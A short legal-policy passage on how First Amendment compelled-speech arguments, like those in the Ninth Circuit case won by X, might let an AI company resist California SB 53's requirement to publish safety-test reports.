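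Legal protections that help companies resist government pressure can also weaken safety laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the social media company X against a California law requiring it to report how it handled hate speech and misinformation, finding that the law probably compelled speech. An AI company that didn't want to describe its models' risks could make a similar argument against California's SB 53. That argument would be harder to win, because reports on safety tests are more factual than opinions about hate speech. If it succeeded, the First Amendment would protect the company's refusal to make its safety pledge public.
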